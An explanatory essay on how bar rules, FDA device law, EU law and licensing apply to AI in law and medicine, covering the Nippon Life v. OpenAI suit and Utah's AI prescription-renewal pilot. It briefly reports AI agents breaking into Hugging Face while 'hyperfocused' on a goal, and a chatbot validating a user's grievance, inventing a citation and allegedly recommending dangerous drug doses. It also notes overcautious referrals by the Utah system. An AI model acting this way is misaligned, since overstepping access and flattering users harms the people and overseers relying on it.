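The Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024) allowed lawyers to use generative AI if they had policies for verifying its use. According to ABA Journal's *Lawyers should take these precautions when using artificial intelligence*, the opinion already ruled out letting AI negotiate claims. The Florida Bar noted that its version of Rule 5.3 refers to a "person", but thought the standards for human assistants were still useful guidance. A proposed ban on delegating certain tasks to AI fits that comparison well, since a paralegal can't take a deposition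 either.

There is also a practical reason for the ban. A lawyer can read a draft before she files it, but she can't check an agent's question to a live witness before the agent asks it. An accepted settlement offer is nearly as hard to take back as a question already asked. When nobody can review work before it takes effect, checking a sample afterward is too late to prevent harm.

The case is weaker for small negotiations. Suppose a client is owed $900, too little to pay for much of a lawyer's time, and says she would accept $600. An agent that can't settle below $600 could do little damage, and without it she might get nothing. A bank would use the same kind of firm limit to control an agent that pays refunds. It is also unclear when an agent "takes" a deposition. A lawyer might sit in the room and read out questions that an agent writes, which would satisfy the wording better than the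 purpose.

The Florida Bar also says lawyers should tell clients when they are communicating with an AI program or when an agent is recording them. Lawyers should warn clients that their chats with an outside company's AI may not be privileged. Colorado Lawyer cites a February 2026 case in which a federal court in New York ruled that a defendant's chats with a publicly available AI tool during a criminal investigation were not privileged. A client who tells the same things to her lawyer's paralegal would normally keep the privilege.

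The Florida Bar's ethics review committee is due to vote on the proposed opinion in the week of 7 December 2026. If the committee approves it, the bar's board of governors would probably take the final vote in the spring.

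## Medical device rules

Professional bodies mostly trust lawyers to check an AI system's work afterwards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks many medical products before they can be sold, and it has long treated some software as a medical product. Its method resembles the one banks use for credit models, except that a government reviewer sees the results before the product goes on sale.

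US law defines a medical device mainly by its intended use. A product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and it does not work mainly through chemical action, as a drug does. For example, a program that measures distances in photographs is ordinary software when its maker sells it to surveyors, but the same program is a device when sold for measuring tumours.

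The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A tongue depressor is in Class I, and its maker can usually sell it without asking the FDA first. Most software that helps with diagnosis is in Class II. A pacemaker is in Class III, so its maker needs premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

Most makers of Class II devices use a route called 510(k), after a section of the statute. The maker compares its product with a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. A maker with no suitable predicate can ask for a "De Novo" decision. If the FDA grants it, the product can serve as a predicate for others. In February 2018, for example, the FDA granted one to Viz.ai for software that checks brain scans for signs of a major stroke and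 alerts a specialist. Other companies then used it as the predicate for their own scan-sorting tools.

### An X-ray tool that fits

Nurses often feed very sick patients through a thin tube that runs from the nose to the stomach. Sometimes the tube ends up in a lung, where liquid food can kill the patient, so the hospital takes a chest X-ray to check. The X-ray then waits in a queue for a radiologist. One of the hypothetical products in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is software that flags X-rays where the tube is probably in the wrong place, so that a radiologist can look at them sooner.

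Device rules suit this tool well. It has one purpose, one kind of input and a defined group of patients, and its maker has tested it on particular X-ray machines. A fixed version gives the same image the same score every time. Each X-ray has a right answer, because a few experienced radiologists can agree on where the tube went. A reviewer can therefore judge most of the tool's performance from two numbers, the share of misplaced tubes it catches and the share of correctly placed tubes it wrongly flags.

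The difficulty comes when the maker has collected more X-rays and wants to retrain the software on them. A maker must go back to the FDA before making any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or any major change to its intended use. Retraining can easily count as such a change. If the maker had to file a new submission every time, it might retrain less often, and hospitals would keep using the weaker version.

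### Approving changes in advance

The FDA suggested a way round this in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes when it first applies, and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The maker can then make those changes without asking again. The agency published its advice on these plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. Healthcare Dive reported that the agency has already authorised plans in all three review routes.

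A plan has three parts. The FDA's X-ray example uses letters where a real plan would have numbers, so the figures below are only illustrative.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists a few specific changes. Here the maker plans to retrain the software so that it catches at least 90% of misplaced tubes instead of 85%, and to make it work with more X-ray machines. The maker must also state how often it will update the tool, whether a person or the software makes each change, and whether every hospital gets the same version.

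The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release. The test X-rays must be separate from the ones used for training and should generally come from different hospitals. Suppose the maker tests the retrained version on 4,000 X-rays, 400 of which show a misplaced tube:

| Measure | Original version | Limit in the plan | Retrained version |
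|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced tubes caught | 85% | At least 90%, with the whole 95% confidence range above 85% | 91% (range 88% to 93%) |
| Correct tubes flagged by mistake | 10% | Whole range below 12% | 10.5% (range 9.5% to 11.5%) |

The new version passes. If the test had included only 100 misplaced tubes and the software had caught 91 of them, the range would have been about 84% to 95%, and the maker could not have released it under the plan.

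The limit on false alarms exists because the tool works by reordering the queue. A hospital that takes 1,000 of these X-rays a month might have 30 misplaced tubes. At a 10% false alarm rate, the software also flags 97 correctly placed ones. At 20% it flags 194, so the dangerous cases wait behind them.

Makers could satisfy such limits without improving anything, so the details of the protocol matter. Performance could decline gradually. If each update could raise the false alarm rate by two percentage points over the previous version, five updates could take it from 10% to 20%. The FDA's example of software that monitors patients in intensive care prevents this by having the maker compare each update with the original device. An update could also pass by luck. If a maker trained 20 versions that were no better than the original, and each had a 2.5% chance of passing an independent test by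 accident, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one passed. The protocol should therefore cover how the maker keeps its test data locked away, and a careful reviewer would also ask how many attempts the maker may make.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change. For instance, if most of the new X-rays come from adult wards, the retrained software might get worse at reading children's X-rays, and the maker has to explain how its tests would catch that.

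When a version passes, the maker releases it, updates the instructions, tells users what changed and keeps the records. A maker that doesn't follow the plan will probably need a new submission, even if the plan covered the change itself. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to use a different method to measure the right answers than its protocol describes, so it must make a new submission. A serious departure from the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop the maker.

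A plan also can't change what the device is for. If the X-ray company uses the same images to teach its software to find collapsed lungs, it needs a new submission even if the new function is as accurate as the old one, because finding collapsed lungs was not in the plan. This limit is sensible for an X-ray tool, but it makes the plan much less useful for a model that can do thousands of things.

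### The evidence behind cleared devices

By July 2025, the FDA's public list of AI devices had about 1,250 entries, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most reached the market through the 510(k) process, which requires a maker to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an older one, but not that it improves patient outcomes.

The published evidence on authorised AI devices is thin. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2024) looked at 521 of them and found no published clinical validation for about 43%, and randomised trials of only 22. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) found that only 3.6% of the FDA's summaries for 692 devices reported the race or ethnicity of the patients whose data the makers used. A hospital therefore often can't tell whether the test patients resembled its own. The makers may have given the FDA more than they published, so these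 figures are better evidence of what hospitals can find out than of what reviewers saw.

Recalls are harder to interpret. In *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025, Lee and colleagues counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices, or about 6%. Roughly 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. Many recalls only require a software fix, so a recall doesn't show that patients were harmed. But the 890 devices without a recall aren't necessarily sound, because a maker can't recall a device for a fault it doesn't know about. A radiologist who finds a misplaced tube near the back of the queue may deal with it without reporting the software's mistake.

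So the rules don't work perfectly even for narrow tools. They do give everyone a stated purpose and measurable limits to argue about.

### A general-purpose model on the ward

Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant for its doctors. A software company built it on a general-purpose model, which the FDA calls a foundation model. The assistant reads a patient's record, answers questions, drafts letters and suggests diagnoses and drugs.

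The maker of a general-purpose AI assistant would struggle to define its intended use. In a single morning, a doctor might ask the assistant to shorten a discharge letter, explain a rare blood disorder and choose an antibiotic for a patient with kidney disease. Testing the antibiotic advice properly could take as much work as testing an entire X-ray tool, and it wouldn't show whether the assistant explains the blood disorder correctly. Intended use also depends largely on what the maker claims. A developer whose terms say that its chatbot is not for medical use has a good argument that the chatbot isn't a device, even if thousands of doctors ask it about doses.

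The assistant's answers also vary, which changes what a test score means. Suppose two assistants each answer 90% of test questions correctly. One always fails on the same questions, such as doses for children, so the maker can find the pattern and warn doctors. The other has a 10% chance of getting any question wrong each time. A doctor who asks it the same question twice will get one right answer and one wrong one 18% of the time, and the maker can't warn her which questions to avoid. The answer can also depend on how the doctor words the question, which can't happen with an X-ray.

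A change control plan assumes that the maker decides when to retrain, tests the result and then releases it. Here, as with the bank's refund agent, the developer of the underlying model makes the changes. When the developer retires the version the software company uses, the company has to move to a newer one, which the FDA would probably regard as a significant change. The agency aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker's replies. If the developer gives less notice than the whole process takes, the hospital has to do without the assistant or use a version the FDA hasn't cleared.

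The hospital then adds its own instructions. It might tell the assistant to keep answers under 100 words and to prefer drugs that the hospital pharmacy stocks. Both instructions are reasonable, but the maker never tested the assistant with the word limit, which might lead it to leave out a warning that the patient's kidney test is missing. The FDA allows for "local adaptations" in change control plans, where a device changes differently at different hospitals, but the maker has to describe in advance what would justify each change. The maker can't test free text that a hospital hasn't written yet, though it could offer a menu of approved settings instead. Even ten settings with three options each would give 59,049 combinations, so the maker would have to test a sample and hope that the settings didn't interact badly in the rest.

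A maker could fit the assistant to the rules by limiting it to choosing antibiotics for adults with pneumonia, fixing the model version and instructions, and testing the result. The FDA could probably review that product much as it reviews the X-ray tool, though the same patient might not always get the same answer. But the hospital would lose most of what it wanted to buy, and its doctors would probably keep asking a general chatbot about everything else.

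### The exemption for decision support

The assistant may never need FDA review at all. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
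- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The X-ray tool fails the first condition. The hospital's assistant might meet it by reading the radiologist's written report instead of the X-ray. Software that advises patients directly remains a device.

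The FDA published this version on 29 January 2026, replacing one from 6 January that had itself replaced guidance from 2022. The law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), reports that critics of the 2022 text, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it added conditions that weren't in the statute. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency sought no public comment on the January revision, which was unusual for a change of this size. The FDA's commissioner at the time presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the text hardly mentions AI.

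The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA still considers that a device. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules. Its examples show how fine the distinctions are:

| What the software does | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
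| Lists treatments for heart failure, based on clinical guidelines, for a doctor to consider | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Recommends one antibiotic, based on symptoms, hospital stays and past antibiotics | A device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | A device, but the FDA does not enforce the rules |
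| Predicts the risk of heart trouble in the next 24 hours | A device under full oversight |

Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the updates as incremental, while Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) describes a significant shift, partly because the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software that week. For generative AI, Sheppard Mullin is probably closer to the truth, because people who ask a chatbot which antibiotic to use usually want one answer.

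The outcome then depends on the fourth condition. The FDA recommends that makers meet it by explaining in plain language how they developed and tested the software, what data they relied on, and what is missing from the patient's record. The FDA says software for urgent decisions can't meet the condition, because a clinician won't have time to review the basis for its advice. It also cites automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion, which can lead a doctor to follow bad advice or miss a problem because the software raised no alert.

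An AI assistant can meet part of this condition without anybody understanding how the model works. If it recommends an antibiotic and cites the relevant guideline, the doctor can check whether the guideline supports the choice, even if the assistant's account of its own reasoning is false. This works best for a product that retrieves its answers from a fixed set of guidelines. An assistant that answers from its general training has a weaker case for meeting the condition, because the FDA keeps full oversight of software that bases a specific diagnosis on information nobody can trace to accepted sources.

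Checking a citation won't reveal what the assistant left out, such as a second guideline that warns against the antibiotic for patients with kidney disease. A lawyer has the same problem when an AI agent leaves out a case.

Doctors also need time to check the software's recommendations. A hospital doctor with 20 patients and five recommendations a day for each would need more than three hours to spend two minutes on every recommendation. But the condition depends on what the maker designed the software to allow, so an assistant that shows its sources may meet it even if doctors never open them.

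If the assistant meets all four conditions, its maker doesn't have to show the FDA any test results or report serious injuries to the agency, as device makers must. The hospital can still run its own tests, and a doctor who follows bad advice can still face a malpractice claim. But no regulator is responsible for noticing if the same assistant makes the same mistake in 200 hospitals.

### The European comparison

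European rules put more weight on assessment before sale. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions generally falls into at least the second-lowest of the EU's four risk classes, so an independent certifier, called a notified body, has to assess it. The EU has no general exemption for advice that a doctor can review, so the hospital's assistant would usually need a certificate if its maker sold it for suggesting diagnoses. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules.

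The AI Act adds further duties for AI in such products, though they do not apply yet. Like the FDA, EU lawmakers let a maker settle future changes at the first assessment. The Act also covers the hospital's extra instructions, at least in principle, because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the original provider's duties. A hospital that only asked for shorter answers would presumably argue that the change wasn't substantial.

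Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. In their example of software that looks for bleeding on brain scans, one radiologist checks each scan, a senior colleague audits the decisions, and a safety officer monitors the software for declining performance. The American exemption relies only on the first check, and a doctor looking at one recommendation at a time would have trouble noticing a slow decline.

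### What the FDA is considering

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a group of outside experts, held its first meeting in November 2024, on devices that use generative AI. In its briefing paper, the FDA acknowledged that questions remained about how to regulate these devices. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site.

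The FDA had not settled on an approach by September 2026, when MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The FDA has cleared tools built on large general models, such as Aidoc's rib-fracture detector in early 2025, but that detector flags scans for one finding and doesn't write answers. Hospitals use generative AI for tasks such as writing up consultations, but makers sell those products as clerical software. Some generative devices may soon reach patients another way. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), on a site that summarises health news, describes a federal approach that lets medical AI reach patients first, with proof of safety coming later.

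On 18 August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026). The paper is not guidance or draft guidance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that it contains 26 questions, including some about AI agents. The FDA paper's main ideas address some of the difficulties with the hospital's assistant.

The FDA would judge risk by how serious a wrong answer could be and by how much the device does on its own. This is similar to how the OCC sorts banks' AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a letter from the business lobby, supports the idea with some changes but opposes extending the framework to software outside the legal definition of a device. An assistant that qualifies for the decision-support exemption would therefore not be covered.

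The FDA is considering assessing a generative AI device's competence instead of testing every possible use. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, published by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation, quotes the agency as drawing inspiration from "how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". The assessment would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use, according to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, a briefing by the law firm Katten. This would suit a broad assistant better than hundreds of separate submissions. An examiner can ask a young doctor about 50 topics and make a fair guess about the rest, because people who understand heart failure usually know something about kidneys. But the FDA would have to test whether an AI system's abilities are related in the same way, rather than assume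 they are.

The FDA suggests that the upstream developer voluntarily give it a confidential file about its model, which the agency could consult when reviewing a device built on that model. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compared the developer to a company that makes gel capsules for drugs. The company may not want to share its recipe with drug makers, but the FDA needs to know it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that filing would not amount to approval, and that the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

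Banks would like a similar file, since their examiners rarely see anything from a model's developer. But a capsule recipe changes far less often than a model does. A company with such a file for drugs must tell the drug makers who rely on it about any changes. A similar duty for AI developers would help device makers at least as much as the file itself. Katten notes that monitoring after sale might also have to cover the underlying model.

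The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, and their advice conflicted, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Groups representing hospitals and doctors want device makers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because the makers are best placed to evaluate them, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). This argument is fair for the assistant as sold, since a doctor doesn't have time to run thousands of test cases. It is weaker once the hospital adds its own instructions, such as telling the assistant to be brief. Only the hospital knows about that instruction and can find the patient whose missing kidney test the assistant then failed to mention.

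## Professional licences and AI that serves the public directly

When a hospital's AI assistant suggests an antibiotic, a licensed doctor can reject the suggestion, but a patient at home who asks a chatbot which antibiotic to take may act on an answer that no licensed person has seen. Under licensing law, a court could treat the company behind the chatbot as an unlicensed practitioner, or a state could let the AI practise within limits.

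American doctors finish medical school, pass a national exam in three parts and work under supervision for at least a year before a state lets them practise alone. The licence covers a defined set of tasks, called a scope of practice, which is narrower for some professions than others. A pharmacist in Utah may give a patient an emergency refill of a drug she already takes without asking the prescriber, but only for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. After complaints, a licensing board can reprimand a doctor, restrict or suspend his practice, or take away his licence.

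In a licensed profession, people without a licence may not do the work at all. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026), licensing exists to maintain professional standards and protect the public from abuse and fraud. It also protects licence holders from competition. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes how some American states once let almost anyone practise law, while Illinois restricted it to protect litigants from incompetent "pretenders". In the late 1800s corporations also began to do legal work, so lawyers faced stronger competitors.

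### A chatbot and a settled lawsuit

Graciela Dela Torre received disability benefits through her employer's insurance until the insurer, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, stopped them in November 2021. She sued, then settled in January 2024. Nippon paid her, she gave up any further claims, and the court closed the case for good. When she asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it, he reminded her that she had signed a release.

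According to Kalish's account of the insurer's claims, she then uploaded her correspondence with the lawyer to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT said he had. She fired her lawyers and used the chatbot to write a motion to reopen the case. The court denied the motion in February 2025, National Law Review reported. Nippon says she later filed more than 60 documents written by ChatGPT, including one with an invented citation.

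In March 2026 Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois for interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the court process, and practising law without a licence. It wants $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

Illinois has two statutes on unlicensed legal practice. The Attorney Act, from the 1800s, bars any person from practising law without a licence. The Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917 bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers the 1917 act the obvious fit for a company with a chatbot, but Nippon Life (2026) pleaded the Attorney Act. The complaint quotes a very broad Illinois Supreme Court definition of legal practice, which includes "all advice to clients" in matters connected with the law.

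OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss Nippon's lawsuit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) adds that OpenAI thinks Nippon should complain about the people who misuse ChatGPT. The company also told the court that ChatGPT advances access to justice, and that a program that predicts the next words can't have the knowledge or intent Nippon alleges.

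Nippon replied that OpenAI is responsible for its own tool, and that OpenAI itself formed the intent through how it trained the model. Nippon has since cited OpenAI's report on the July 2026 incident in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI described those agents as "hyperfocused" on their goal, which sounds more like intent than predicting words. The case was still pending in October 2026.

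Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by praising ChatGPT's legal skills while denying that it gives legal advice. These positions conflict less than he suggests, since a legal textbook can be useful without intending anything. But intent matters mainly to the other two claims. The licensing claim depends on what service OpenAI provided, and Illinois defines the practice of law broadly, which makes that question awkward for the company.

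Courts reached different conclusions in older cases about books and software. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed a bestselling guide to avoiding probate, because a book gives the same advice to every reader. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that a program for writing wills and leases amounted to practising law. The state legislature quickly exempted software that clearly tells buyers it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court vacated the ruling. ChatGPT is less like the book than the Texas program was, because it read one woman's letters and commented on them.

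If Nippon wins on this claim, OpenAI would have no easy way to comply. A person who practises law without a licence can go to law school and get one, but most US states don't let a company owned by non-lawyers practise law. OpenAI would have to stop ChatGPT from giving tailored legal help in Illinois or accept the risk of more lawsuits. If it stopped, many people would lose a source of legal help. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their serious civil legal problems.

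Dela Torre is a poor example of that need, because she had a lawyer and he gave her the right answer. A licence is supposed to protect the client from bad advice, but Nippon, which is suing, was the client's opponent. Its losses are real, but courts can already punish people who repeatedly make baseless filings, whether or not they have a lawyer.

### Claims about medicine and therapy

In October 2026 the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, they say ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that controlled her seizures, and that she died. They allege that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence.

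At least two other suits include the same charge. MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis, Florida pastor alleges* (2026) reports a man's claim that the chatbot's advice delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lung. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a family's claim that ChatGPT recommended increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations of drugs.

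These plaintiffs can sue without the licensing argument. The overdose suit, for example, also claims that the product was defective and the company negligent. But the licensing argument could change what a jury expects of ChatGPT. Jurors who compared it with a doctor would expect it to ask about past seizures before changing an epilepsy drug, and to refuse if it couldn't supervise the change. A comparison with a search engine would set a much lower standard.

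Some legislatures have answered this question in law, at least for therapy. Since August 2025 Illinois has reserved therapy for licensed professionals, who may use AI for scheduling and notes. AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Nevada passed similar limits that year. California passed a narrower law that bans AI from implying that its advice comes from a licensed health professional, and the family in the overdose case has invoked it. New York legislators have proposed letting people sue over chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

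The Illinois law is easy to apply to an app that advertises AI therapy, but harder to apply to a general chatbot when a man tells it he hasn't slept since his father died and gets an hour of sympathetic questions in return. The company can say it never offered therapy, though that distinction may not matter to the man.

### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Utah chose the opposite policy. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can waive state rules for companies testing AI. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a New York start-up that runs a health chatbot, and the service started in January 2026. The agreement's text is in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

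Doctronic's AI may renew prescriptions that a licensed person wrote, and each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. It may renew about 190 drugs, including treatments for blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances or injections. It may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

A patient first proves who she is and photographs her pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database for anything more recent. The AI then asks what a doctor should ask, including what the drug is for, whether it works, whether she has side effects and what else she takes. If everything fits the guidelines, the system sends the renewal to her pharmacy. If the answers conflict or suggest a problem, the case goes to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who can see that an AI produced the renewal.

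Physicians check less as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What a physician reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reported that physicians would check 250 renewals in each class of drug. The agreement requires 250 patients in total, a much weaker test that averages little more than one patient for each of the 190 drugs.

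The AI has no licence. Instead, the state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice for 12 months, as long as the company follows the agreement. Either side can end the arrangement at any time. Federal law is a separate obstacle, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

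The agreement leaves injured patients free to sue. Medical Economics reported that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance that covers the AI, according to company officials, though the agreement doesn't require any. But Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Oddly, the state hadn't dealt with this before the first patient signed up. Four months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals.

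### What the first months showed

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the first five months of the pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second looked at the case. At least one of them approved in 97% of cases. The AI sent the other 28% of requests to a physician, and reviewers thought 31% of these referrals were overly cautious.

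The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because only the disagreements got a second opinion, which could only raise the score. A fair test would also have a second physician review some of the renewals that the first one approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. Even at these rates, if the service handled 100,000 requests a year, it would grant about 2,200 renewals that neither physician would have approved on the information available. Most of them might be harmless, but five months of results can't show how many are.

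About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, so a physician was approving everything.

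Doctors objected more to the process than to the numbers. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and urged the state to suspend it. It argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical decision, and that patients whose refills nobody reassesses may stay on an outdated treatment for years. State officials refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan, physicians were still checking every renewal, and the board's role was advisory. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

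The board was right about the risk, and the state's own memorandum partly supports its view. Doctronic has access to records of which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but may not have the patient's medical record, which could include recent kidney tests or a hospital doctor's note to stop a drug. The AI office accepted that such gaps matter most for long-term illness, which the pilot treats, but it rejected requiring patients to share their records or see a doctor by video. Doctronic would only have to encourage this and record why patients declined. The office also proposed dropping flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and requiring recent laboratory results for blood thinners such as apixaban. The original list was supposed to exclude drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

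Utah went further in October 2026 by adding three pilots, for first prescriptions of acne drugs, refills, and plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the acne service, from Nolla Health, costs from $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. A first prescription requires a diagnosis, so letting AI issue one is a significant step.

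### The argument for access

The best argument for these pilots is that many patients don't have the careful doctor the licensing board describes. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, according to an estimate in the memorandum. Doctronic, which charges $4 for its service, gives the example of a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills weeks before any doctor can see her and skips doses in the meantime (quoted in Medical Economics). Researchers have linked missed medication of all kinds to roughly 125,000 US deaths a year, although faster refills would prevent only some of these deaths.

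Ordinary refills are often careless too. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests after barely looking at the records, and telehealth companies have for years renewed drugs for patients they have never met. Pharmacists in most states can extend a prescription using only the dispensing history. The state's memorandum is fair on this point, because it also notes that a pharmacist has things the AI lacks, such as a conversation at the counter and perhaps some memory of the patient.

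AI that renews prescriptions should be compared with the care patients would otherwise get, which for some is none. That comparison favours letting AI renew a common blood pressure drug. The case is weaker for a blood thinner, because a wrong renewal can cause a fatal bleed and a patient without recent tests probably needs the appointment more than the refill.

### Garfield and the solicitors behind it

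A law firm can serve people directly with AI while remaining subject to ordinary professional discipline. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, which provides its services through AI. The firm helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, and its letters start at £2.

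A plumber with a £1,500 unpaid invoice can't sensibly hire a solicitor, because the winner in the small claims court usually can't recover legal fees. Garfield's AI reads the invoice, writes to the customer and prepares the court claim if the customer doesn't pay. It takes no step without the plumber's approval. The regulator also barred it from proposing case law, where invented citations are most likely.

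Named solicitors answer for everything Garfield's system does, and the firm must carry professional insurance like any other. If the system sends a hundred false claims, the regulator can close the firm and fine or strike off the solicitors, who value their careers. This resembles American lawyers' duty to supervise AI, except that the client deals directly with the system and the solicitor stays in the background. The arrangement suits debt claims, which are alike enough for a solicitor to learn a lot from checking a sample, but it would be less convincing for custody disputes, which vary more.

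English law also allows more unlicensed help. It reserves a short list of activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people, and anyone may give general legal advice. If Dela Torre had been in England, a chatbot that told her she had a case would probably have broken no licensing rule, though writing 60 court documents for her might have raised harder questions.

### Could the AI hold the licence?

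Some experts would license the system itself. David Blumenthal and Bakul Patel proposed in *NEJM AI* in 2024 that regulators treat generative AI in medicine more like a new kind of clinician than a device, with training, tests and supervision. Eric Bressman and colleagues similarly suggested exams, a period of supervised practice and a defined scope in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025. In Congress, David Schweikert's Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI count as a prescriber if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved or cleared it. In July 2026, when the Associated Press reported on Utah, state and federal law still didn't allow AI to handle prescriptions.

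The exam is the easiest licensing requirement for AI to meet. Nippon mentions in its complaint that ChatGPT passed the bar exam with 297 points, well above the 266 that Illinois requires. But the model that earned that score was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and a newer model was the default by the time Dela Torre turned to ChatGPT nearly two years later. The exam also doesn't test whether an adviser will tell an angry client that she is wrong.

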